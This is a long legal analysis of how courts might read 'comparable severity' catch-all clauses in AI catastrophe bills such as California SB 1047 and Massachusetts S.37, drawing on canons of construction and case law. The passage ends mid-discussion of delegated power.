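# Catch-all clauses for harms "of comparable severity" in AI catastrophe laws

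## How lists of catastrophic harms work and how courts read their last clause

Several American bills on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the companies that build the most capable models, and tie those duties to the risk of a catastrophe. Most of the bills define catastrophe with a list of a few kinds of event, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid, and set a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Some end the list with an item covering other grave harms "of comparable severity". The best-known example is California SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. No AI law in force appears to contain such an item, so no court has interpreted one, and any statement about how a judge would read it is a prediction from decisions on other statutes.

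A numeric definition is a legal definition of severe harm that depends on the number of deaths or injuries, or on a dollar amount of damage. The specific events it names are the listed harms. A catch-all clause, which judges also call a residual clause, is a general clause at the end of the list that covers items the list does not name. A definition without one is a closed list. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" for the whole definition, while California SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses "catastrophic risk".

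### What the numbers do and what they miss

Numerical thresholds make it easier to tell in advance what a definition covers. A company can more easily assess whether a failure of its product might kill fifty people than whether it would be "catastrophic", a word that its lawyers, a regulator and a judge may all interpret differently. A high threshold also keeps the duties from applying to ordinary accidents, which other law already covers. SB 53, for instance, sets its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The named events tie the harm to the dangers the legislators had in mind, so that a company is not responsible for every large loss in which its product played some part.

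Suppose a harbor town requires ferry operators to plan against any "major harm", meaning (a) a sinking that kills ten or more people, (b) a fire on board that kills ten or more people or causes $5 million of damage, or (c) any other grave harm of comparable severity. Without item (c), the list can miss a harm in two ways. First, the harm can fall below the thresholds. This happens with a fire that kills nine people and causes less than $5 million of damage, and with grave harms that nobody measures in deaths or dollars, such as the loss of irreplaceable archives. Second, the harm can meet a threshold but have a cause that the list does not name, such as a gangway collapse that kills twelve people.

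Item (c) plainly helps with the gangway, but its effect on the nine-death fire is less clear. In ordinary speech nine deaths are comparable to ten, but if (c) covers the fire, the number ten in (b) has no effect. Courts resist that result under the rule against surplusage, the presumption that no part of a statute is redundant. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has also accepted that redundancy is common in statutes and that the best reading of a statute sometimes leaves some in place. Still, a court would probably hesitate to let a catch-all clause lower a figure that the legislature had set for the same kind of event.

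The catch-all clause creates uncertainty for the operator, who could previously check a plan against two events and two figures but now also has to guess what other harms a judge might find comparable.

### Two readings of "comparable severity"

Suppose next that the ferry company's bookkeeper steals $8 million from the crew's pension fund. On a severity-only reading, the clause covers any harm as bad as the listed ones, however it arises. The theft exceeds the $5 million figure, so the operator should have planned against it. On a severity-and-kind reading, a harm must also resemble the listed ones in type or cause. The clause would then not cover the theft, because sinkings and fires are physical accidents on the water and embezzlement is not.

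The gangway collapse counts under either reading. Spoiled food that kills eleven passengers is a harder case, because the severity-and-kind reading requires deciding what sinkings and fires have in common. The poisoning counts if the common feature is deaths on board, but not if it is damage to the vessel. Much of the argument over a real clause would be about this choice.

### The interpretive rules

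Judges approach such questions with canons of construction, which are presumptions about what statutes mean. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, divides them into semantic canons, about how people use language, and substantive canons, which favor or disfavor certain outcomes. A statute's text and context can rebut any canon, and the canons sometimes conflict.

*Noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its associates") is the semantic canon that an unclear word takes its meaning from the words around it. Reed Smith's *Reading insurance policies context is key* gives an example from West Virginia. An insurance policy excluded damage from "flood", which it listed with surface water, waves and tides. A water main broke and water seeped into an office building. The state's supreme court held that "flood", read alongside the other listed terms, meant a natural disaster,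 so the exclusion did not apply.

*Ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a related canon for catch-all clauses, holds that general words after a list cover only things of the same kind as those listed. *Fun with Reverse Ejusdem Generis* (Wexler, 2020) gives the example of a provision on "apples, bananas, grapes, oranges, and other foods", where "other foods" would likely mean other fruits. The canon comes up often in American litigation. Wexler's search of a legal database for the phrase returned nearly ten thousand cases.

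The rule of lenity is a substantive canon that resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Courts turn to it only when their other tools leave the statute ambiguous, and it would have little direct application to a law that carries only civil penalties. The canons help a court choose a meaning for a clause, whereas under the constitutional doctrine of void for vagueness, the court strikes down a law that is too unclear to give fair notice or to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

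### How a court applies *ejusdem generis*

The method has three steps: find the list, find the feature its items share, and test the new item against that feature. Judge Stras (2025) applied them for a federal appeals court in *Christopherson v. Cinema Entertainment Corporation*. A moviegoer had sued a theater chain for passing data about her viewing to Meta. She relied on a 1988 privacy statute that applies to businesses that rent, sell or deliver "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". Stras held that the word "similar" in a catch-all phrase triggers the canon.

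The list here had a single entry, the cassette. Relying partly on the word "materials," Stras took its relevant feature to be physical existence. A customer can hold a cassette, play it at home, pause it, rewind it and lend it to a friend. A theater screening lacked that feature, because the ticket buys only a seat and the film runs from start to finish. The plaintiff had stressed instead that theaters also deliver sound and pictures, and that the same films later came out on cassette. If the court had chosen that resemblance, the screening would have had a much better chance, so the outcome depended mostly on the second step, choosing the relevant feature.

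The canon's defenders usually say that it matches how people talk. Someone who lists four fruits and adds "other foods" is probably still thinking about fruit. A second defense is based on the rule against surplusage. If the general words already covered everything, the drafter had no reason to write the specific ones. The Congressional Research Service reports that judges defend canons in general by citing their long history and the stable background they give legislatures, courts and regulated parties. It also notes that scholars have questioned whether the semantic canons describe real usage.

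Courts set the canon aside if its second step fails because the listed items have no feature in common, or only one so broad that it excludes nothing. They also set it aside if it would leave the catch-all clause with nothing to cover, which would make the clause redundant. A California appeals court said in 1914, in an opinion that Wexler quotes, that the canon's use is "to carry out, not to defeat, the legislative intent", and that it yields to the principle that every part of a statute should have its proper force. An express exception can also be a reason not to apply the canon. If the drafters exempted something quite unlike the listed items, they presumably thought the general words would otherwise cover it.

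Drafters can also try to exclude the canon. A clause covering other harms "whether or not similar" to those listed leaves little room for the canon to apply, and an entry on British and Irish usage in the legal research service Lexis+ lists "of any description whatsoever" and "without limitation" as phrases that can displace it. Weaker phrases, such as "including but not limited to", are less dependable. Adams Drafting's *Another Case Holding that “Including But Not Limited To” Is Restrictive* reports an insurance dispute in which the court confined an exclusion to natural events even though the policy used that phrase.

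### Where the canon came from

Lawyers commonly trace the canon to the *Archbishop of Canterbury's Case* (1596), a dispute about tithes (church taxes) that Edward Coke reported. A statute of Henry VIII gave the Crown any religious house that came to it by dissolution, surrender, forfeiture and similar routes, "or by any other means", and freed the land from tithes. A college at Maidstone had passed to the Crown under a later Act of Parliament. Its new owner's tenant claimed the exemption, arguing that an Act of Parliament was one of the "other means".

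The court disagreed. It reasoned that the named routes were all "inferior means", while an Act of Parliament was the highest form of conveyance. Drafters who wanted to include an Act would have put it first rather than leaving it to the end of the list. The general words therefore meant other means of similarly low standing. On the same logic, according to the report, a statute that began with colleges and deans and ended with "others having spiritual promotions" did not reach bishops. The judges in these cases compared things by rank, which is closer to comparing them by severity than the canon's modern name suggests.

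According to Wexler, the Latin phrase had appeared in a case about a statute by 1619. A later formula, credited to the English judge Lord Tenterden, joined the two ideas by requiring that things under the general word not be "of a quality superior to or different from" the things listed. Applied literally to a law on catastrophes, the first half would exclude a harm far worse than any on the list, which no legislature would want. Modern accounts concentrate on the second half. The best-known, *Reading Law* (2012) by the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, confines the canon to general words that follow a list, which is where the AI bills put theirs.

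### When the clause itself names severity

In the cassette statute, the word "similar" had no qualifier, so the court had to work out what kind of similarity was required. A clause on harms "of comparable severity" specifies that the similarity is in severity. A natural argument is that the drafters have already done the second step, and that a judge who also requires the harms to be alike in kind is adding a condition they left out.

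Older Supreme Court cases point both ways on whether the specific items in a list limit the general words that follow. In an 1818 case that Wexler discusses, the Court considered a piracy statute that punished murder, robbery and any other offense that would carry the death penalty on land. Chief Justice John Marshall described the general words as adding all other capital crimes, and did not suggest that those crimes had to resemble murder or robbery. The defendants were robbers, however, so the outcome did not depend on this reading. In 1931 the Court considered a law on stolen vehicles that named automobiles, trucks and motorcycles, and then "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". It held that the law did not cover airplanes, although they literally fit that description.

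The closest modern parallel comes from federal sentencing. A court may shorten a prison term for "extraordinary and compelling reasons", and a policy statement lists them: grave illness, failing health in old age, a dependent relative with no other caregiver, and abuse by prison staff. It then adds other circumstances "similar in gravity". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2023), the notice that adopted this wording, clearly supports a severity-only reading. The Commission considered requiring likeness "in nature and consequence" but decided that likeness in gravity was enough. It preferred to leave further guidance to reviewing courts rather than try to predict every ground for relief.

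Two federal appeals judges nevertheless found that the listed circumstances were of one kind. In *United States v. Bryant*, Judge Nelson (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit, considered a prisoner who had taken part in a gang shooting at sixteen and argued that his youth was a reason for release. Nelson wrote that the listed circumstances involve danger to the prisoner's health or safety or a severe burden on dependents, and that they generally arise after sentencing. Youth at the time of the crime has neither feature, so it was not "similar in gravity". The second feature is striking because when a hardship begins has no obvious bearing on how grave it is.

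In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Hall* (2026), the panel reversed a sentence reduction based on its own precedents, and Judge John Nalbandian wrote separately about the catch-all clause. He accepted that the prisoner's circumstances did not have to resemble the listed ones in nature and consequence, and he took "gravity" in its dictionary sense of importance or seriousness. He still applied *ejusdem generis*, reasoning that all four listed circumstances involve a risk of death or serious injury, so the catch-all clause probably does too, and "gravity" means "real, tangible danger". Otherwise, he warned, the clause would make the rest of the provision redundant. Nalbandian wrote only for himself, but his argument is easy to apply to a list of mass-casualty events.

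The Fourth Circuit read the clause more loosely. In *United States v. Shaheem Johnson*, Judge Gregory (2025) upheld a sentence reduction for a drug trafficker whose accomplices had received far shorter terms. Gregory took the clause to mean that the policy statement's list is not exhaustive, and did not look for a feature that the listed reasons share. The dissenting judge objected that the listed reasons were all changes that occur after sentencing. Justice Barrett (2026), writing for the Supreme Court in *Rutherford v. United States*, has since held that the Commission's policy statement cannot override the courts' reading of the underlying statute. That case concerned changes in sentencing law, not the words "similar in gravity", but it gives lower courts less reason to defer to the Commission's broad intentions.

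These decisions concern early release, an exception to the finality of criminal judgments that both Nelson and Nalbandian wanted to keep narrow. An AI safety statute exists to prevent harm, which might favor a broader reading, but Stras refused to stretch the cassette statute merely because it was protective. On balance, an American court would probably look for some likeness of kind even in a clause that mentions only severity, though which likeness is much harder to predict. If a court reading the ferry ordinance settled on physical danger, the clause would cover the poisoned passengers but not the stolen pensions. If it followed *Bryant* and added a feature unrelated to severity, such as damage to the vessel, the clause would not cover the passengers either.

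## California SB 1047: the clause that set the pattern

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. It would have regulated developers of "covered models", which at first meant AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions. Most of a developer's duties concerned the risk of "critical harm".

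The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that went to the governor, lists four such harms. In each case a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm:

- (A) mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
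- (C) mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct, if the model acts with limited human oversight, the conduct causes death, great bodily injury or the loss of or damage to property, and a human who did the same would be committing a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- (D) other "grave harms to public safety and security", if they are "of comparable severity" to those in (A) to (C).

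The dollar figure applies only to cyberattacks and to criminal conduct by a model. A radiological bomb that closed a port for years but killed nobody would not count under (A), whatever it cost.

The bill does not define "mass casualties". Emergency services use the phrase for incidents that overwhelm local ambulances and hospitals, which in a rural county could mean a dozen injured people. The $500 million alternative in (B) and (C) suggests a much larger event. "Casualties" usually includes the wounded, so a court that settled on a number would still have to decide whether to count only deaths. This uncertainty carries over into the catch-all clause, because a judge has to compare the unlisted harm with the listed ones, and the list gives no number for loss of life.

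From 2026, the bill would have adjusted the dollar amounts each year using California's consumer price index, rounding to the nearest $100. At 3% inflation, one adjustment would have raised $500 million to $515 million. The catch-all clause has no dollar figure, but its threshold would presumably have changed too, since it depends on a comparison with (B) and (C).

Three exclusions apply to the whole definition. A harm does not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, if the model was combined with other software and did not materially contribute to that software's ability to do the damage, or if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable the harm. All three concern the model's contribution to the harm, so a court cannot use them to infer how far the drafters thought the catch-all clause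 would otherwise extend, as it might have done with an exclusion for an unusual type of harm.

### What depended on the definition

The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to describe the protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the tests for that risk, and the conditions for shutting the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

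After release, the developer had to send the attorney general a yearly statement assessing the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause. It also had to report certain safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The whistleblower provisions also used the term "critical harm", and they protected employees who warned about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

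To comply, developers would have had to decide in advance what the catch-all clause covered. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice make nerve gas, but testing for "other grave harms" requires first deciding which harms those are. The bill gave no official the power to make that decision. The state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds by regulation and issued guidance, which developers would have had to consider, on preventing critical harms, but it would have had no authority to interpret or extend the definition of critical harm.

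The attorney general could have sued over violations. For a first violation, the main civil penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later ones, up to 30%. For a model at the $100 million minimum, that would have been up to $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages, and issued injunctions.

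The main penalty applied to violations that caused any death, bodily harm, theft or harm to property, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety, even if no critical harm had occurred. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes an August amendment, which the AI company Anthropic had requested, as allowing suits only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. But the enrolled text allows suits in more cases, because its penalty provision does not use the term "critical harm" and its injunction provision does not require any harm. A court would therefore probably have had to interpret the catch-all clause in a dispute over whether a developer should have tested for some danger, perhaps after an accident far smaller than a catastrophe.

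### How the wording changed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) already had the catch-all clause, including the words "comparable severity", when Wiener introduced it on February 7. The April 16 version kept the clause unchanged. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing, also titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), paraphrases the bill's wording as "other comparably severe threats".

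The wording of the catch-all clause and the thresholds in the cyberattack and crime items changed as follows.

| Version (2024) | Opening words of the catch-all clause | Threshold in (B) and (C) |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 to April 16 | "Other threats to public safety and security" | $500 million of damage |
| June 5 | "Other grave threats to public safety and security" | $500 million of damage |
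| Committee amendments of June 18 | "Other grave harms to public safety and security" | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| Enrolled text, August | "Other grave harms to public safety and security" | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, with new conditions on the model's role |

The clause was originally part of the definition of "hazardous capability", a model's capability to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. "Critical harm" was defined only by cross-reference to that list. The June amendments dropped "hazardous capability" and made "critical harm" the central term. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by committee staff, explains that this simplified the bill and closed a loophole.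 Under the old wording, the bill might not have covered a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have done the same harm just as easily with a knife.

Removing the difficulty test broadened the catch-all clause along with the rest of the list. A harm could now count even if someone could have caused it fairly easily without a covered model. The committee replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for publicly accessible information, which became the first of the three exclusions in the enrolled text.

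The word "grave" entered the clause between April 16 and June 5. It seems redundant, since any harm comparable to mass casualties is grave. But it slightly favors a narrower reading, because a court applying the rule against surplusage might look for additional meaning and conclude that a harm must be serious in character as well as expensive. For example, a rumor that took $500 million off a company's market value would match the dollar figure, but few people would call it a grave harm to public safety.

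Changing "threats" to "harms" corrected a mismatch, because the February text compared threats, which may happen, with harms that had already happened. Under the June wording, a near miss no longer counted as a critical harm, although developers still had to guard against the risk of such harm. The committee's staff did not explain this change separately, but it was probably part of rewriting the bill around critical harm.

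The amendments to the listed harms affected the catch-all clause at least as much. Under the February text, a cyberattack on hospitals that killed hundreds of people and caused $50 million of damage would have fallen outside (B), where the threshold was only monetary. The catch-all clause was the obvious way to cover such an attack. After the committee added mass casualties to (B) and (C), the clause was no longer needed for such cases, which had been its most important use.

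Later amendments limited the listed harms in other ways. They narrowed the cyberattack item to attacks that the model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The crime item first covered any conduct that would violate the Penal Code, then in June only serious or violent felonies. By August it covered any crime with a sufficiently culpable mental state, but only if the model acted with limited human oversight. The Legislature added no matching condition to the catch-all clause.

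### What people said about the clause

People debating the bill in the Legislature said very little about its catch-all clause. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described "the level of potential carnage" that the definition required, summarized the three listed harms, and mentioned the clause in part of one sentence. The Assembly committee's staff explained the June amendments topic by topic but did not discuss the clause. They usually summarized the whole definition as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

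Wiener also left the clause out. In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he described catastrophic harm as a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon "or harm exceeding $500 million". Ari Kagan, who testified for one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill concerned "an extremely narrow category of risks" and gave the examples of a destroyed electric grid and another pandemic. A judge could quote the hearing to support either a test of size alone, which is how Wiener's summary sounds, or a short list of disasters, which is how Kagan's sounds. Neither was trying to explain the catch-all clause, so their remarks would deserve little weight.

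Industry groups often complained about vagueness, but mostly in provisions other than the catch-all clause. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". A coalition it led told the Senate committee that the assessment of a "hazardous capability" introduced novel concepts and standards. The definition of that term included the catch-all clause, but the passages the committee quoted do not single it out. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, came closer to criticizing the clause when it complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". But its main concern was responsibility for what other people did with a model. At the June hearing, CalChamber's witness, Ronak Daylami, concentrated on the thresholds for covered models, the shutdown requirement and liability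 for misuse.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but wanted a broader definition. It told the Senate committee that the $500 million figure was "remarkably high" and hard to assess in early testing. It asked the bill's author to remove the figure from the cyberattack and crime items, and to count property damage from the weapons in (A). The Legislature made neither change. The catch-all clause might already have covered some of these cases, such as the radiological bomb in the port, but the passage the committee quoted does not mention that possibility.

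Commentators also tended to simplify the definition. The legal blog Inside Global Tech restated the catch-all clause without comment, and its summary applied the $500 million alternative to the weapons item, which has no dollar figure in the bill. Online critics gave the clause more attention, sometimes in arguments about deepfakes and misinformation. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader feared that the state's supreme court would interpret the bill "in whatever way seems politically convenient". Someone replied with an offer to bet that the courts would follow the text.

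Newsom's veto message did not mention the catch-all clause, and nothing in it suggests that the clause contributed to the veto. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and size, which could leave out smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

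### The California authorities

California codifies the idea behind *ejusdem generis* in section 3534 of its Civil Code, which reads, in full, "Particular expressions qualify those which are general." The section is one of a group of maxims that the code describes as aids to applying the law, so it does not require a narrow reading of every general phrase. Two California Supreme Court decisions show how the principle works.

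*Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991) concerned the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by businesses. The landlords required tenants to have an income of at least three times the rent, and the plaintiffs, who lived on public assistance, argued that this was unlawful discrimination. The Act named sex, race, religion and several other characteristics. It had no catch-all clause, but earlier decisions had treated the named characteristics as examples, which left the list open. The court still held that the Act did not cover economic status. It reasoned that, unlike income, the characteristics named in the Act and those added by earlier courts were all personal, such as a person's origins, physical attributes or beliefs.

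In *People v. Arias* (2008), the court considered a law against hiding drugs in a vehicle's "false compartment". The statute defined the term as any space intended or designed for concealing drugs, "including, but not limited to," altered fuel tanks, modified factory equipment and added compartments. Despite the broad definition and the words "not limited to", the court rejected the prosecution's reading. It held that an unmodified space that came with the vehicle did not qualify, because all the examples involved some change to the vehicle.

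Both cases favor developers, since in each the court limited an expressly or effectively open list to things with a shared feature. However, neither statute specified how an unlisted item had to resemble the listed ones, while SB 1047 specifies severity. *Arias* was also a criminal case, in which doubts about meaning favor the defendant, but the enrolled bill's penalties were civil. Earlier versions had required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, a requirement the Legislature removed before the final vote.

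### The case for a severity-only reading

If SB 1047 had become law and the attorney general had sued a developer for ignoring an unlisted danger, the state's lawyers would have begun with the words "of comparable severity". The clause does not require a harm to resemble the listed ones in cause or type, and California's Code of Civil Procedure tells judges not "to insert what has been omitted". The drafters knew how to write such requirements, because (B) and (C) contain many of them.

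The state could also have argued that the list is too varied for *ejusdem generis*. A person makes a nerve agent, a hacker disables a grid and a model commits fraud on its own. These events have different perpetrators, methods and victims, and their most obvious common feature is scale. If scale is their only common feature, applying the canon would still make severity the test.

Two other parts of the bill support this argument. Section 7 directs courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and the opening findings warn of "novel threats to public safety and security". Legislators worried about novel threats would have wanted a clause that could cover dangers they had not foreseen. But the examples in the findings are all weapons, which a developer could quote in reply.

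The drafting history also helps the state. The Legislature revised the listed harms repeatedly and changed the catch-all clause twice without ever requiring the unlisted harms to share a cause with the listed ones, so the state could argue that the omission was deliberate.

### The case for a severity-and-kind reading

The developer's lawyers would have pointed out that the clause covers "other" grave harms "to public safety and security". This wording implies that the listed harms are harms to public safety and security, and that any unlisted harm must be one too. Even the state would have had to accept this limit, so severity alone would not have been enough. An enormous loss confined to a few private investors, for example, would match the dollar figure but would probably not be a harm to public safety and security.

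How much the phrase excludes depends mainly on what "security" means. The bill defines critical infrastructure by its importance to "physical security, economic security, public health, or safety". A developer could argue that the drafters named economic security when they meant it, so "security" alone, next to "public safety", means protection from physical danger or attack. The state could answer that the same definition shows that the drafters understood security to include the economy.

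Next, the developer would have had to identify what the listed harms have in common. Physical danger does not fit this list well, though it is a natural candidate and Judge Nalbandian chose something close to it in *Hall*, the sentencing case. A model that stole $500 million without human help would probably satisfy (C), and a cyberattack on a payment system could satisfy (B), even if nobody was hurt.

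Wrongdoing better describes what the three listed harms have in common, since they involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack and conduct that would be a crime with a culpable mental state. If the catch-all clause is limited to harms that share this feature, it would not cover an innocent malfunction. For example, if a model controlling hospital equipment made an ordinary mistake that killed hundreds of patients, the harm would be as severe as the listed harms, but it would resemble an industrial accident more than an attack or a crime.

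The developer's best argument, however, is the rule against surplusage. The Code of Civil Procedure tells courts to prefer a construction that gives effect to every provision where possible. Suppose an extortionist gets general advice from a model and uses it to attack a dam, causing $700 million of damage. The advice materially enabled the attack but did not amount to precise instructions, so (B) does not apply. If (D) covers every public harm above $500 million, the attack is a critical harm anyway, and the requirement of precise instructions makes no difference. A severity-only reading would also cover crimes that a model committed under close human supervision, which (C) leaves out. The Legislature added these conditions by amendment, and a court would be reluctant to treat them as pointless.

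The state could reasonably have replied that the conditions still matter on its reading, because a harm that meets them qualifies automatically. For any other harm, the state would have to prove that it was grave, that it affected public safety and security, and that its severity was comparable. A $500 million theft from a single hedge fund could count under (C) without any of that proof. But the state could prove all this for almost any disaster that narrowly missed (B), so the conditions would rarely decide a case.

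The surplusage argument can also go too far. Most harms someone might bring under the catch-all clause narrowly miss one of the listed items. The radiological bomb in the port misses (A) because it kills nobody. The hospital malfunction misses (C) because an ordinary mistake is not the kind of crime (C) requires. If missing a listed item always ruled out the catch-all clause, the clause would cover almost nothing and would itself be surplusage.

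A court could avoid both results by asking whether the Legislature had deliberately left the harm out. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a particular provision prevails over a general one when they conflict. The requirement of precise instructions is a particular provision about cyberattacks on infrastructure, so the catch-all clause should not cover the attack on the dam. By contrast, suppose a model helps someone attack a stadium with drones carrying ordinary explosives. (A) names other types of weapon, but nothing in the bill or the committee analyses suggests that legislators considered and rejected conventional weapons. That attack is probably the clearest example of a harm that the catch-all clause would have added.

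The bomb in the port is a harder case, and a court could reasonably decide it either way. Its effects and means are both close to those on the list, but (A) requires mass casualties, and the Legislature did not act on the Future of Life Institute's request to count property damage. That inaction is weak evidence of a deliberate choice, because the request was a suggestion in a letter and there is no sign that legislators voted on it.

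A California court would probably have required the harm to be somewhat similar in kind to the listed examples, as the state supreme court did in *Harris* and *Arias*. The words "public safety and security" would have made that easy, because they supply a shared feature that the judge would otherwise have to find. It is much less certain that the court would also have required wrongdoing. *Arias* supports that requirement, since the court there relied on a feature present in every example. The instruction to construe the act liberally and the clause's emphasis on severity both count against it. The outcome for the hospital malfunction would depend on whether the court required wrongdoing.

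## Massachusetts S.37: letting the attorney general decide what is comparable

In January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Barry Finegold filed a bill in Massachusetts that reused most of its definition of critical harm. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), or S.37, has the same three listed harms, $500 million figure and three exclusions. Its catch-all clause covers "other grave harms to public safety" whose severity is comparable to that of the harms "described herein", "as determined by the attorney general". The attorney general, who would also have brought the lawsuits, would have decided first whether an unlisted harm was comparable, whereas the California bill would have left that decision to a judge.

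Developers' duties are close to those in California's SB 1047, but the maximum fines are half as large, at 5% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 15% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the maximum fines are $5 million and $15 million.

### How the wording differs

| | SB 1047, enrolled text | S.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the definition | "any of the following harms" | "a harm", followed by a list that begins with "including" |
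| What the unlisted harm must affect | Public safety and security | Public safety |
| What it must be comparable to | The harms in (A) to (C) | The harms "described herein" |
| Who decides | Nobody named, so a court | The attorney general |

The word "including" could have had the largest effect. Read literally, it makes the four items examples, so any harm a covered model causes is a critical harm, even a $200 billing error. Other parts of S.37 give support for reading the list as either open or closed. The definition of "employee" covers people who work for wages, "including" contractors and corporate officers, which is clearly not a complete list. But in several other places the drafters wrote "including, but not limited to", which suggests that they would have used that phrase here if they had meant the list to be open.

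Under the rule against surplusage, a court would most likely have treated "including" as careless drafting and read the four items as the whole definition. If every harm already counted, the casualty and dollar thresholds would have no effect, and there would be no reason to ask the attorney general to add more harms.

S.37 drops "and security," which narrows the harms the attorney general could have added. California could have argued that "security" extends to the economy. A Massachusetts attorney general would have had to find a grave harm to public safety, and a week without card payments would be hard to describe that way. S.37's definition of critical infrastructure names economic security and safety separately, so the drafters apparently saw them as different. On the other hand, some of the listed harms can be purely financial, as in SB 1047.

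The phrase "described herein" is less specific than California's reference to (A) to (C). It could in theory refer to the whole chapter, including the ordinary injuries and thefts in the penalty section, but a court would almost certainly read it as referring only to the definition.

The bill also leaves unclear which questions the attorney general would have decided. Under the rule of the last antecedent, courts often apply a trailing phrase only to the words nearest to it. On that reading, "as determined by the attorney general" would apply only to comparable severity, and a judge would have decided independently whether a harm was grave and whether it affected public safety. If the phrase applies to the whole item, the attorney general would have decided those points too.

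### Before the harm or after it

S.37 sets no date, form or procedure for a determination. The developers' duties suggest that a determination should come in advance, because a company cannot test for a harm that an official designates as critical only later. On that reading, the catch-all clause covers nothing until the attorney general makes a determination. Developers would have had to address only the three listed harms at first, adding others as the attorney general announced them. This would have been much easier to follow than the clause in SB 1047.

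The wording does not rule out a decision made after the harm occurs. Suppose a developer releases a model in March without testing whether it can pilot armed drones, and in June attackers use it to kill hundreds of people in a stadium. In July the attorney general determines that the attack is of comparable severity and sues over the missing test. The state could argue that the clause exists for this situation, because an attorney general who has to name harms in advance can add only those that someone has already thought of.

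The usual way to make an advance decision binding is by regulation, but S.37 gives the power to make regulations to the secretary of technology services and security, not the attorney general. The secretary could also have convened an advisory board to study emerging capabilities for critical harm. The board's technical advice would have gone to the secretary, while the attorney general decided what was comparable. The attorney general could still have published a list or a policy statement, and the secretary could perhaps have issued a regulation setting a procedure for determinations.

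The timing of the attorney general's decision also matters to whistleblowers. S.37 would have protected employees who reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and told the attorney general. If an unlisted harm did not count as critical until the attorney general decided that it did, an engineer who warned about a danger that nobody in government had considered might have had no protection under that provision.

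### How a Massachusetts court would review the decision

S.37 does not make the attorney general's determination final. A developer could have challenged it when defending against a lawsuit, or perhaps earlier by asking a court for a declaratory judgment.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. That decision rests on the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it would not have bound a Massachusetts court reviewing the attorney general's definition. Massachusetts courts have traditionally given substantial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute it administers. Even under *Loper Bright*, a legislature may expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and S.37 does so about as expressly as a statute can.

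A Massachusetts judge would therefore probably have asked only whether the attorney general could reasonably have found the harm comparable. If the attorney general had adopted the severity-only reading, the developer would have had to show that it went beyond what the statute allows. The developer could still have used *ejusdem generis* to argue about the outer limit of the attorney general's power. But the hospital malfunction, which a California court could have decided either way, would probably have counted if the attorney general said it did. Massachusetts elects its attorney general every four years, and a successor could presumably have taken a different view.

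Courts would have deferred least to the attorney general's determination if it first appeared in a complaint. They distrust interpretations that an official adopts for a lawsuit, and here the plaintiff would have been certifying part of its own case. S.37's list of factors for judging whether a developer took reasonable care, such as the quality of its safety protocol, adds to the concern because it is addressed to the attorney general instead of the court.

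### Delegated power and fair notice

The Massachusetts constitution separates legislative from executive power, which limits how much lawmaking the Legislature can hand to an official. In *Chelmsford Trailer Park v. Town of Chelmsford* (1984), the state's Supreme Judicial Court asked whether the Legislature had made the fundamental policy decisions itself, whether it had given enough direction, and whether there were safeguards against abuse.

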